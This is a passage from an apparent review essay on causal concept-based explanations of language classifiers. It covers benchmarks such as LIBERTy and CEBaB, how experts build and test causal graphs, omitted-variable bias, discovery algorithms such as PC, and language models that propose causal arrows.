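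### A winner that uses no graph

The best method on LIBERTy was matching with an encoder trained only to predict the label. It needed only the texts, their labels and the value of the concept under study, with no information about which concepts were confounders or mediators. This appears to be evidence against the idea that an accurate estimate requires a causal graph.

However, it still got about a quarter of the signs wrong, averaged over the five models. Its error was lowest, at 0.16, when the explained model was DeBERTa, which is the same kind of network as the encoder and was trained for the same task. The error was 0.39 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the label teaches the encoder which features matter for the task. If so, this training should help most when the explained model has learned to use the same features.

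A similar method had failed on CEBaB, where an encoder trained on star ratings did no better than random matching. Its estimates were closer to the reference effects than the random ones by Euclidean distance, but further by cosine distance, which measures error in direction. This may have happened because the method looked for reviews with the same rating as the original. The model gives two such reviews nearly the same prediction, and the small difference between the predictions can be in any direction. It is unclear why this didn't also ruin the results on LIBERTy, so an analyst with a new data set can't know which outcome to expect.

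Rounding also makes the reference effects in LIBERTy less sensitive to whether a method accounts for the arrows in the causal graph, because it removes many small downstream changes. For example, making an applicant male adds only 0.4 to the degree value before rounding. We can calculate from the equation that this changes the degree for about 39% of the women in the population. For the other 61%, nothing downstream changes, so a method that holds everything else fixed is correct. Other interventions have larger downstream effects.

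Exact concept matching shows a similar pattern. It holds every other concept fixed, including the mediators, so it should do worst on the nurse and applicant data sets, where most concepts affect other concepts. Its errors there were 0.41 and 0.46, compared with 0.48 on the disease data set, where most concepts have no such effects. The data sets differ in too many other ways for this to show that mediators are harmless, but other sources of error were evidently at least as important.

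LIBERTy could have tested the claim directly but did not. Toker and colleagues left Gat and colleagues' causal encoder out of the comparison, so generation was the only method that received information from the graph. A fairer test would run the same matching procedure three times, holding fixed every other concept in one run, only the confounders in another, and a set taken from a deliberately wrong graph in the third. Any difference in error would then come from the graph. LIBERTy's equations are public, so anyone could run this test.

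### The objection that the graphs are invented

LIBERTy's graphs have some basis in research. The nurse graph comes from a study of workplace violence in Minnesota, and the other two draw on medical knowledge and labour statistics. The equations are much cruder. The education equation codes Black applicants as 0, Hispanic applicants as 1, White applicants as 2 and Asian applicants as 3, and treats these codes as quantities. An Asian applicant therefore starts 1.2 points above a Black applicant of the same age and gender, on a scale where one point is a degree. A critic can reasonably ask what we can learn about real applicants from a method's success on data generated this way.

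Toker and colleagues reply that they don't aim to describe the real world. An explanation is faithful or unfaithful to a model, whatever the model has learned, so a benchmark needs only precise interventions and exact counterfactuals. Real data can't supply these because nobody knows the full mechanism that produced the data.

This is a good defence of using the benchmark to compare methods, since a method that can't recover known effects in a simple invented world is hard to trust in a complicated real one. But it goes too far in treating the reference effects as facts about the model alone, because they are total effects and so also depend on the arrows in the invented causal graph. GPT-4o never saw LIBERTy's data in training, yet its reference effect for gender includes the effect of whatever extra education the equations assign to men. With different equations, a different explanation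 of the same GPT-4o would count as faithful. The ranking of methods might change too, particularly between those that hold mediators fixed and those that don't.

The same issue affects what Toker and colleagues conclude about demographic bias. They found that changing a concept moved the predictions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o less than those of the trained models, especially for race, gender and age. They believe this reflects deliberate mitigation by the developers. For job applicants, the effect of gender was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for DeBERTa. But all of the 0.21 could come from the changed degrees and their consequences, in which case gender itself might have no direct effect on GPT-4o's predictions.

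GPT-4o also responded weakly to concepts that no developer would try to suppress. Its figure for professional certificates was 0.23, while DeBERTa's was 0.73. In the nurse interviews, it responded more to race than any other model did (0.72, compared with 0.35 for DeBERTa). Mitigation may explain part of the pattern, but much of it could also come from GPT-4o generally responding less to most of the concepts in the job applications.

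Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues later used 1,448 texts from LIBERTy's disease data to study how language models relate symptoms to diagnoses. LIBERTy's equations can't provide the correct answers for that study, because they describe how the texts were produced, and a language model may connect the symptoms in some other way.

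## Graphs drawn by experts and the cost of getting them wrong

LIBERTy's designers knew the correct graph because they wrote the equations themselves. Anyone who explains a deployed model has to get the graph from subject experts, who can be wrong.

Gat and colleagues think drawing a causal graph is worth the effort in fields such as healthcare, where a clinician needs more than a correlation. A graph of symptoms describes patients rather than a classifier, so a hospital could reuse it for every model that reads the same messages. Healthcare is also a good field in which to check how well people draw such graphs, because medical researchers have published them for more than two decades.

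### How experts draw a graph

An expert lists the concepts, orders them by time where she can, and then considers each pair. Twelve concepts make 66 pairs. For each pair, she has to choose an arrow in either direction or no arrow, and ask whether something missing from the list causes both.

De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *Building causal models in pain research*. They followed a workshop procedure adapted from *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to know whether poor executive functioning, roughly difficulty holding attention and switching between tasks, keeps people in severe chronic pain. Eight researchers met over two half-days. They agreed on the exact cause and outcome, listed possible common causes and ordered them by time. They then drew an arrow from each variable to every later one and argued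 about which arrows to remove. When unsure, they kept the arrow.

Leaving an arrow out of a graph is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow means that the effect is exactly zero, while an arrow allows an effect of any size, including almost none. Omitting an arrow therefore needs more justification. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) recommends assuming an arrow between any two variables unless there is theory or evidence against it.

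This advice works well when the order of events determines an arrow's direction. A childhood injury can affect pain at fifty, but not the reverse. The advice is harder to follow when a patient reports all her symptoms in one message. A doctor who doesn't know whether the cough or the sore throat came first has to choose a direction in order to keep the arrow between them. The pain researchers had the same problem with lifestyle factors such as diet and exercise, which could be confounders or mediators. They treated these factors as mediators and planned to repeat the analysis treating them as confounders.

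De Paepe and colleagues also compared graphs from different sources. Seven people with chronic pain suggested 60 factors in a separate workshop, and a third graph came from the variables that five earlier studies had controlled for. Each source supplied variables that the others lacked. The patients' suggestions added medication side effects and later trauma to the final graph as common causes, and pacing and inconsistent care as mediators. The final graph had 18 confounders, while the earlier studies had controlled for one to eight.

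That comparison is a little unfair to the earlier studies, which were about how chronic pain develops rather than why it persists, and a longer list of confounders isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, the exercise suggests that a graph from a single group of experts will leave out things that other people know.

### What published graphs look like

Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs, but only 144 made a graph available. The median graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows, and the median share of possible arrows was 46%, so a typical graph ruled out more than half of the possible effects. Only eight articles cited evidence for any of their arrows, and none reported checking the graph against the data. The graphs were also hard enough to read that the reviewers miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of the 144 on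 their first pass.

Practice seems not to have improved much since. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Researchers stated no basis for the arrows in 50 of the graphs and reported expert involvement in 11. In 39 cases, they adjusted for different variables from those their own graph implied. Some lacked data on a confounder, while others added variables that the graph gave no reason to include.

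Neither review measured whether the graphs were correct or how far off the resulting estimates were, and a team may consult experts without reporting it. Still, in this field, which Gat and colleagues chose as their example, readers usually can't find out why an arrow was included, let alone why another was left out.

### Reversed and missing arrows

In the clinic's archive, reversing the arrow between cough and sore throat switches the cough's estimated effect between 0.54 and 0.30 and changes which symptom ranks first. Sometimes both directions are right. In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) gives the example that exercise affects body weight, but very heavy people also find it harder to exercise. A researcher with yearly records can adjust for weight in the year before she measures exercise, so she is unlikely to be adjusting for a consequence of that exercise. A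 clinic with one message per patient can't do this because it has no earlier records.

The harm from a missing arrow depends on where it should have been. If the expert leaves out the arrow from cough to sore throat, the analyst will hold sore throat fixed and report the direct effect, 0.30, as though it were the total effect. If the expert leaves out an arrow into cough, the analyst may fail to adjust for a confounder, even though the archive records it. Leaving out an arrow between two concepts that the analyst holds fixed anyway usually does no harm.

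### A missing concept

Now suppose that an infection causes both coughs and fevers, that patients mention both, and that the model's score is

f = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.5F

where F is 1 for a fever and 0 otherwise. Nobody has labelled the messages for fever. Write p₁ for the share of coughers who have a fever and p₀ for the share among everyone else. Coughers average 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5p₁ and the others average 0.2 + 0.5p₀, so the raw contrast for cough is

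0.3 + 0.5(p₁ − p₀)

The first term is the cough's effect and the second is error. If 60% of coughers and 20% of the others have a fever, the error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the cough appears to have an effect of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For any model that adds up its concepts, it is

bias = γ × δ

where γ is what the missing concept adds to the score, and δ is how much more common that concept is in texts with the concept under study than in texts without it, once the analyst has held the adjustment set fixed. The bias disappears if either number is zero, and it doesn't shrink as the archive grows. If coughing caused the fevers, though, the same 0.2 would be a genuine part of the cough's total effect.

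The error also depends on the method. A language model that deletes the cough and leaves the fever alone will give the correct 0.3 even if nobody listed fever as a concept, but matching will not, because the matched message may come from a patient without a fever. When the missing concept is a mediator, matching has the advantage, because the rewritten message leaves the mediator unchanged when it should have changed too.

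Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct the bias without knowing which concept is missing. Their Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer works as follows:

1. It converts the text into a list of numbers, using a language model's internal activations.
2. It removes from those numbers everything that a linear formula could predict from the recorded concepts. Gao and Chen call the remainder pseudo-concepts.
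3. It fits a linear model that predicts the explained model's output from the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. To estimate an effect, it changes the concept's value in the linear model and subtracts the explained model's actual output for the original text.

They tested it on CEBaB's restaurant reviews by hiding every combination of one or two of the four concepts. The errors below use only Euclidean distance, so they tend to be higher than the averaged errors given earlier for the same benchmark.

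| Method | BERT, one hidden | BERT, two hidden | Llama 3, one hidden | Llama 3, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCE | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Causal proxy model | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Concept matching | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

MCCE performs about as well as the causal proxy model, even though it doesn't need the human-edited pairs of texts that the proxy model needs for training. MCCE looks stronger by cosine distance, but three of the four cosine figures for Llama 3 with one concept hidden are identical to those for RoBERTa, which may be a copying error. MCCE also clearly beats S-Learner, a regression on the recorded concepts alone. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from hidden concepts.

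The algebra suggests another explanation. Step 2 makes the pseudo-concepts uncorrelated with the recorded concepts, and adding uncorrelated variables to a least-squares fit doesn't change the coefficients that were already there. In the clinic, the pseudo-concept would be F − 0.2 − 0.4C, the part of fever that cough doesn't predict, and the fitted model would be

f = 0.3 + 0.5C + 0.5(F − 0.2 − 0.4C)

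This reproduces every score exactly, yet the coefficient for cough is still 0.5.

The improvement probably comes from step 4. Suppose a patient with a cough and a fever has a score of 1.0, and removing the cough would lower it by 0.3. A linear S-Learner has no information about her fever, so it predicts the average score of patients without a cough, 0.3, and estimates a fall of 0.7. MCCE uses the pseudo-concept, so it predicts 0.5 and estimates a fall of 0.5. This reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is all omitted-variable bias.

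### A hidden cause of the labels

People also mislabel concepts, and the cause of a mistake can affect the input as well. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, studied this in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts from an input and then predict its category from the concepts. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 312 concepts such as back colour. One annotator marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, apparently because of the colours and reflections in the photograph, although the average annotation of green backs for that species was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If lighting affects both the pictures and the annotations, a model can learn to predict green backs from the lighting.

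To correct for this, they replace each annotation with the average for its species before training. This cancels the influence of lighting if lighting is unrelated to species. (Econometricians call a variable like species, which is related to the concept but not to its hidden cause, an instrument.) The corrected model predicted 0.11 for the cormorant's green back. The right species was among the model's five best guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. In simulations, adding more data did not remove the uncorrected method's error, while the correction brought the estimates closer to the truth.

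The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for better explanations than it looks. The corrected annotations are computed from the species, so it isn't surprising that they help predict it. The correction also removes real differences within a species, such as those between the sexes. Bahadori and Heckerman protect the model from a hidden cause by assuming a graph in which that cause has no link to the label. This central assumption is doubtful for birds, since photographers presumably find cormorants near water more often than they find finches there. Somebody still has to judge whether the graph is right.

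### Testing a graph against the data

A missing arrow often has a consequence an analyst can check. In Gat and colleagues' graph of symptoms, loss of taste and sore throat are connected only through Disease 1 and the cough. Among patients with equally severe coughs, those with sore throats should be no more likely than the others to have lost their sense of taste. If they are, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause.

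In this example, the check also provides evidence about the arrow's direction. If sore throats cause coughs instead, loss of taste and sore throat should be unrelated among patients overall but related among patients with the same level of coughing. This test isn't possible with an archive that records only coughs and sore throats, because either direction fits the data equally well. A graph with every possible arrow can't fail such a test, since it implies no independences. Keeping doubtful arrows therefore makes a graph safer but harder to test.

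It is also unclear how many failures to tolerate. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) examined three systems with an accepted or well-founded graph: proteins in human immune cells, the fuel consumption of cars, and a cloud-computing application. The data contradicted 8%, 50% and 22% of the independences that these graphs imply, although a reliable test would contradict a correct graph only about 5% of the time. Judging by a simple count would mean rejecting all three graphs, even though unrecorded causes and unreliable tests can also produce such failures.

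Eulig and colleagues instead keep the shape of the graph, repeatedly shuffle the names of the variables at random, and count the failures each time. The test rejects the expert's graph if more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do at least as well. All three reference graphs passed. The researchers also simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real data, the test typically rejected graphs from experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer.

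Eulig and colleagues argue that doing better than random is harder than it seems, because simulated experts and algorithms that infer graphs from data often fail to do it. Still, they describe a graph that passes as corroborated, not verified. A large graph with one reversed arrow could easily do better than random naming, yet one reversed arrow was enough to change the ranking of cough and sore throat. The test also needs a reasonably large graph. Three concepts can be arranged in only six ways, including the original, so at least a sixth of the shuffles will always do as well as the expert's graph, and the procedure would classify that graph as untestable.

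### Asking how wrong the graph would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for cough and 0.4 for sore throat, and the analyst trusts the sore throat estimate. An unrecorded concept would reverse the ranking only if γ × δ exceeded 0.1. If it added 0.5 to the score (γ), it would have to be more than 20 percentage points more common among patients with a cough (δ). A doctor can say whether she knows of such a symptom.

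This is easier for a model than for a disease in one respect, because an analyst who suspects fever can add it to some messages, run the model and measure γ directly. She then only has to estimate δ. If she doubts an arrow, she can compute the effects under each direction, as De Paepe and colleagues planned to do for lifestyle factors. If the same concept ranks first every time, she doesn't need to know which direction is correct.

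### Working with part of a graph

VanderWeele recommends the disjunctive cause criterion for researchers who can't draw the full graph. The researcher controls for every variable that precedes the exposure (here, the concept under study) and causes the exposure, the outcome, or both. She doesn't need to know how the other variables affect one another. If controlling for some set of the recorded variables would remove the confounding, controlling for this set will too.

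VanderWeele adds two amendments. An analyst should leave out a variable she knows is related to the outcome only through the exposure, because controlling for it can amplify the bias from an unrecorded variable. She should also include proxies for unrecorded common causes, which usually but not always reduces bias.

In the earlier example, tiredness neither caused the cough nor affected the score, so the rule correctly leaves it out and avoids the collider bias. Explaining a model also makes half of the questions easy, because the analyst can query the model to find out whether a concept affects the score. But she still has to know which concepts the cough causes, so the sore throat is as hard to place as before. If she wants to rank twelve concepts, she has to apply the rule to each one, which means judging all 66 pairs. The rule therefore saves work only when she cares about one concept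 or a few.

The guarantee also doesn't apply when no set of recorded variables is sufficient for adjustment. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) warns that the original rule may then perform less well. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) describes another approach, in which the user supplies causal assumptions a few at a time. The process stops when it finds a valid adjustment set or shows that none exists, so the expert doesn't have to draw arrows that the estimate never uses.

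### Whether a wrong graph is worse than none

A wrong graph can make an estimate worse. If coughing causes sore throats, an expert who draws the arrow backwards will adjust a raw contrast that was already accurate and make it wrong. But an analyst who works without a graph also assumes something about the arrows, whether they report the raw contrast or hold everything else fixed.

Tennant and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether graphs lead to more accurate estimates, but find it harder to dispute that graphs expose their makers' assumptions to criticism. They also suggest that, because nobody can know the true process, a graph is arguably wrong only if it misrepresents what its makers believe. That may be a fair standard for reviewing articles, but it doesn't help a patient if those beliefs are mistaken.

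The benefit of openness also depends on who sees the graph. A journal's readers may be able to inspect it, though Deng and Du's results suggest that papers often use a graph to support an estimate that came from a different adjustment set than the graph implies. A doctor at the online clinic would probably see only a number beside the word "cough", without the graph. For her, a wrong graph could well be worse than none, because she would have less reason to discount a number labelled a causal effect than one labelled a correlation.

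An explanation tool could avoid some of this harm by showing the estimates under each graph its experts consider plausible. For the clinic's original archive, the doctor would see that the order of the two symptoms depends on whether coughing makes throats sore, which she may be able to judge.

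## Discovering the graph automatically

A doctor may be able to judge whether coughing makes throats sore, but a hospital that labels its messages for 200 concepts has 19,900 pairs of concepts to judge. Causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from data, make it possible to work at that scale. But they rely on assumptions that a doctor will often find harder to check than whether one symptom causes another.

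### Finding arrows from independences

The PC algorithm, named after the first names of its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the standard example of constraint-based discovery. It works out the graph from which concepts are independent of which:

1. Link every pair of concepts.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other concepts (possibly empty) that makes the two independent when held fixed. If there is one, remove the link and remember the set.
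3. Find two unlinked concepts that both have a link to a third. If the third was not in the set that separated them, it is a collider, so draw both arrows into it.
4. Draw any further arrows that are needed to avoid a cycle or an extra collider.

The clinic's original archive records only coughs and sore throats. The two are associated, so the link between them stays, but without a third concept to give it a direction, the arrow could point either way. The two possible graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences, so no test of independence can distinguish them.

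An analyst can still report the possible effects consistent with the class. In 2009, Marloes Maathuis, Markus Kalisch and Peter Bühlmann proposed a method called IDA, which adjusts for each possible set of a concept's direct causes in turn and reports all the resulting effects. For the cough, the set is either empty or contains the sore throat, so the effect is either 0.54 or 0.30. For the sore throat, the effect is either 0.40 or 0.58.

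IDA avoids listing every graph, which would be impractical for even ten concepts because they allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Ranking concepts by their smallest possible effects can mislead, however. It would put sore throat (0.40) ahead of coughing (0.30), which is wrong if coughing makes throats sore. It is safer to keep the effects from each graph together, with 0.54 for coughing and 0.40 for sore throat in one graph, and 0.30 and 0.58 in the other.

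### How an allergy settles the direction

Suppose the archive also records allergies, which the model ignores. A fifth of patients have one, equally often with and without a cough, and allergies make throats sore:

| | Share with a sore throat |
|---|---|
| Cough and allergy | 96% |
| Cough, no allergy | 76% |
| Allergy, no cough | 60% |
| Neither | 10% |

These shares average to the earlier 80% among coughers and 20% among everyone else. PC removes the link between allergy and cough because the two are independent when nothing is held fixed. Both are still linked to sore throat, and PC separated them without holding sore throat fixed, so it points both arrows into sore throat. Under this graph, the cough's effect is 0.54.

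If sore throats caused coughs, allergies would lead to more coughs by causing sore throats, and 67% of allergic patients would cough, compared with 46% of other patients. In the archive, 50% of each group coughs.

### What the algorithm assumes

The allergy rules out only one of the three original explanations. If an unseen infection caused both coughs and sore throats, allergy and cough would still be independent, and the cough's effect would be 0.30. PC reaches 0.54 because, like Li and colleagues' method, it assumes that there are no hidden common causes. A related algorithm, FCI, drops this assumption and can establish only that sore throats don't cause coughs. The effect could then be 0.54, 0.30 or, if coughing causes sore throats and an infection also causes both, anything from 0.22 to 0.62.

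PC also assumes, as Li and colleagues do, that no independence is a coincidence. Suppose sore throats do cause coughs, but allergic patients take a tablet that suppresses coughing. The tablet could exactly cancel the extra coughs from their sore throats, leaving an archive with the same percentages as before. PC would again give 0.54, although the true effect would be 0.30.

An exact cancellation is unlikely, but a near one can make a test on limited data give the wrong result. Even without any tablet, an archive of 200 messages would contain only about 40 allergic patients. If sore throats caused coughs, a standard test would miss the difference between 67% and 46% roughly three times in ten. PC would then draw the arrow backwards, without the explanation a doctor could give for the same choice.

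### Scoring whole graphs

Score-based algorithms search for the graph that best fits the data, usually with a penalty for extra arrows. This doesn't determine which way an arrow between two symptoms should point. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that an arrow in either direction between two associated variables can fit the data equally well, unless one adds assumptions such as a particular shape for the noise.

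Some newer algorithms of this kind nevertheless seemed to find directions very well in simulated data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to how the data were simulated. Each simulated variable is typically a sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. If X has variance 1, Y is X plus noise of variance 1, and Z is Y plus more noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and sorting them recovers the order. A simple baseline matched the algorithms' results. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, the algorithms could find neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

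Real data may not contain this clue, because variance depends on the units. Recording a fever in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius multiplies its variance by 3.24 without changing what causes the fever. In the clinic's archive, each symptom appears in half of the messages, so both have the same variance and sorting by variance can't order them.

### Asking a language model for the arrows

A language model can suggest arrows from the names of the concepts, without any data. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did better than the best statistical methods on several public data sets. Their results call for caution because they also found that GPT-4, after seeing part of one of these data sets, could reproduce 61% of the rest, as Feng, Qu and colleagues recount in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024). Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal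 Parrots* (2023) that when language models succeed at causal questions, they are reciting causal statements from their training text.

Feng and colleagues could test this idea because the developers of the language model OLMo had published its training text. The statement that smoking causes lung cancer appears 13,652 times in that text, and the reverse appears 99 times. OLMo was more accurate about causal relations that appeared more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between frequency and accuracy. This correlation compares averages over groups of relations, so it would be lower for individual ones. Common relations may also be easier for other reasons. To rule that out, the researchers invented 100 relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each into training documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further. Accuracy again rose with repetition.

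A model that only repeats what it has read might be good enough for the clinic. Medical books cover coughs and sore throats at length, and an analyst who needs an arrow in the graph doesn't much care whether the model reasoned its way to it. Srivastava and colleagues make a similar point about scientists, who often work with a mixture of familiar and new variables. Recitation is more of a problem when the relation is new or depends on circumstances. Feng and colleagues note that rain causes flooding in a monsoon but may not in a light shower, and they found that models can give different answers about the same relation in different contexts.

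### Familiar graphs and new ones

Recitation also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 could list all 37 variables in Alarm, a standard benchmark, from its name alone, which is good evidence of memorisation. GPT-4 also drew every arrow correctly when given the variables of Asia, a small graph about lung disease. This is weaker evidence, since anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer could get some of those arrows without having seen the graph.

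They then collected four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. The scores below are F1 scores, which are 1 when a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones, and 0 when it finds none.

| Method | COVID-19, lungs (11 variables) | Alzheimer's (11) | Swedish buses (11) | COVID-19, complications (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| ICA-LiNGAM, another statistical method | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
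| Language model alone | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC with the language model's graph | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The language model alone had scored 0.93 on Asia but did much worse on the new graphs. Combining it with PC helped on all four. In the combined method, PC keeps every link the language model proposes, even if the two variables look independent in the data, so it can add links to the model's graph but can't remove mistaken ones. When the researchers did remove the links with the least statistical support, the scores fell.

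No method scored above 0.07 on the graph with 63 variables, although automation is supposed to help most with large graphs. The language models in these tests are several generations old, and current ones may well do better. The scores are also limited as evidence because the "true" graphs came from experts. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the published version kept an arrow if two of them drew it. Where no data were available, the researchers simulated some from the experts' graph, which guarantees that the data and the graph agree. A high score therefore means that a method reproduces what experts would have drawn, which can save them time but doesn't reveal where they are wrong.

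Memorisation remains a concern with newer models. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models to name the variables of standard benchmarks. For one benchmark with seven variables, four of the five larger models named all seven and the fifth named six. *DMCD* (2026), however, found no sign that memorised graphs explained the results of its method, in which a language model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables and statistical tests then revise it. To check this, the paper replaced the variable names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the names of the data sets.

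Concept descriptions can reveal causal links even if the model has never seen the graph. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) treats this as a separate risk from recognising a benchmark, and has a language model rate both on a scale from 0 to 10. The clinic would have this problem if someone named a concept "throat irritation from coughing", since the name already indicates that coughing causes the irritation.

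*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) takes the strictest position. It allows language-model agents to prepare data, recommend methods and explain results, but not to supply any arrows or directions. The worry is that users can't tell whether an arrow came from the data or from an association in text. This rule is reasonable for scientific discovery, but the data can't supply the direction of the arrow between the clinic's two symptoms, so the doctor would have to decide it herself. An alternative is to label each arrow with its source and let her overrule the language model's suggestions.

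### Proposing concepts and then testing them

Discovery algorithms need a table of concept values, which raw text doesn't provide. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (2024) introduces COAT, a method that builds this table. A language model reads some of the texts and proposes concepts that might explain an outcome, and COAT records the value of each concept in every text. A discovery algorithm then tests which concepts matter, and the language model uses the results to propose more.

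The test looks for the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of concepts that makes the others useless for predicting it. If the outcome is a classifier's score, it has no effects in the graph, so the blanket consists of its direct causes. COAT could help find the missing fever in the earlier example, because a fever that affects the score would help predict it even with the cough held fixed. Finding the fever wouldn't show whether the cough caused it or the same infection caused both.

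COAT can also produce a graph that allows for hidden causes. In such a graph, a circle at the end of a line means that the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. With the allergy in the archive, the line between cough and sore throat would have an arrowhead at the sore throat and a circle at the cough.

In *CHIME* (Biswas, 2022), people look at the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier and name the concepts they see. A discovery algorithm then draws the graph, so people no longer have to supply the arrows, where experts' mistakes did the most damage in the clinic.

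### A graph of the model instead of the world

All of these methods are meant to recover how concepts affect one another in the world, but a model may connect the same concepts differently. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, describe a hypothetical model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. An arrow from lung cancer to smoking would correctly describe that model, even though lung cancer doesn't cause smoking.

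Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues set out to draw this second kind of graph automatically. They studied three language models (Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) on three tasks: diagnosing migraine, sinusitis or influenza from the LIBERTy texts, judging whether film reviews were positive, and choosing the better of two replies to a Reddit question. Their method has four phases.

**Labels.** The model classifies every text, and its own answers replace the correct ones, since the aim is to explain what the model does.

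The model reads small batches of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the classes. For each text, it then records which classes each concept appears to support. For example, a headache might support both migraine and sinusitis. The method discards concepts that are usually absent or that usually support every class equally.

**Counterfactual chains.** Real texts cover few of the possible combinations of concepts, so the model writes new ones. It rewrites an original text to try to strengthen or weaken the connection between one concept and one class, then rewrites the result, and so on. For example, "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" becomes "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes a sign of migraine. The method keeps a rewrite if it made the intended change without disturbing too many other concepts. Otherwise the model gets feedback and up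 to five more attempts. Each chain has 11 rounds, and each round goes through all the concepts, so with five concepts one text produces up to 55 new ones.

An algorithm called σ-CG infers the graph from the enlarged collection. It permits cycles, because a model might use each of two concepts to interpret the other. The researchers require that the prediction cause nothing and that the text affect the prediction only through the concepts.

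The diagnosis and film-review tasks each had one graph per model. The Reddit questions were too varied to share one, so each question had its own graph, 76 in all across the three models.

### Judging a graph without the right answer

Nobody knows the true graph of a language model's inference, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether a variable's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. Each cell below gives the accuracy of a simple regression that uses the direct causes, followed by the average accuracy for sets that leave out at least one of them.

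| Model | What the regression predicts | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choice of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | Model's answer | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| | Concepts | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Model's answer | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
| | Concepts | 0.53 / 0.48 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Model's answer | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
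| | Concepts | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.80 |

The direct causes performed better everywhere, by 1 to 11 percentage points. They ranked among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. By chance, they would do so in about 12% of cases for the model's answers and 27% for concepts.

The comparison is fairly easy to pass because the average includes sets with little useful information. It also can't detect a reversed arrow between two concepts. In the clinic's archive, a cough and a sore throat each predict the other with 80% accuracy, so an arrow in either direction would pass equally well.

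This approach is also somewhat circular, because the regression predicts the model's diagnosis from the model's own labels of which diseases each symptom supports. A good result might mean only that those labels agree with the diagnoses. The regression still mispredicted about a third of the diagnoses, so either the concepts leave out something the model uses or the regression is too simple to capture how the model combines them.

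The researchers report that adding the counterfactual texts made the regressions more accurate on average for all three models. But they had enlarged the test set with the same procedure, so training on generated texts would be expected to help. They also found that the graph stopped changing as the chains grew for Gemini and Qwen, while small differences persisted for GPT-OSS. A stable graph could still be wrong, because more texts from the same process would repeat any bias in that process.

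For diagnosis, all three models' lists included fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two added fatigue. The lists for film reviews varied more, with only enjoyment common to all three. Headache is missing from every diagnosis list, although in LIBERTy's equations it is the one symptom that other symptoms cause. It may have been left out because it did too little to distinguish the three diseases. That omission may be sensible when describing the model, but an analyst who wanted the total effect of light sensitivity in LIBERTy's population would be missing the mediator.

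### Explainers and models with a graph inside

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, train a second model that uses a causal graph over the concepts to imitate a classifier's scores. Experts or a discovery algorithm must supply the graph. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the concepts capture everything the classifier uses. They tested it on photographs of birds and on records of online purchases, some of them fraudulent.

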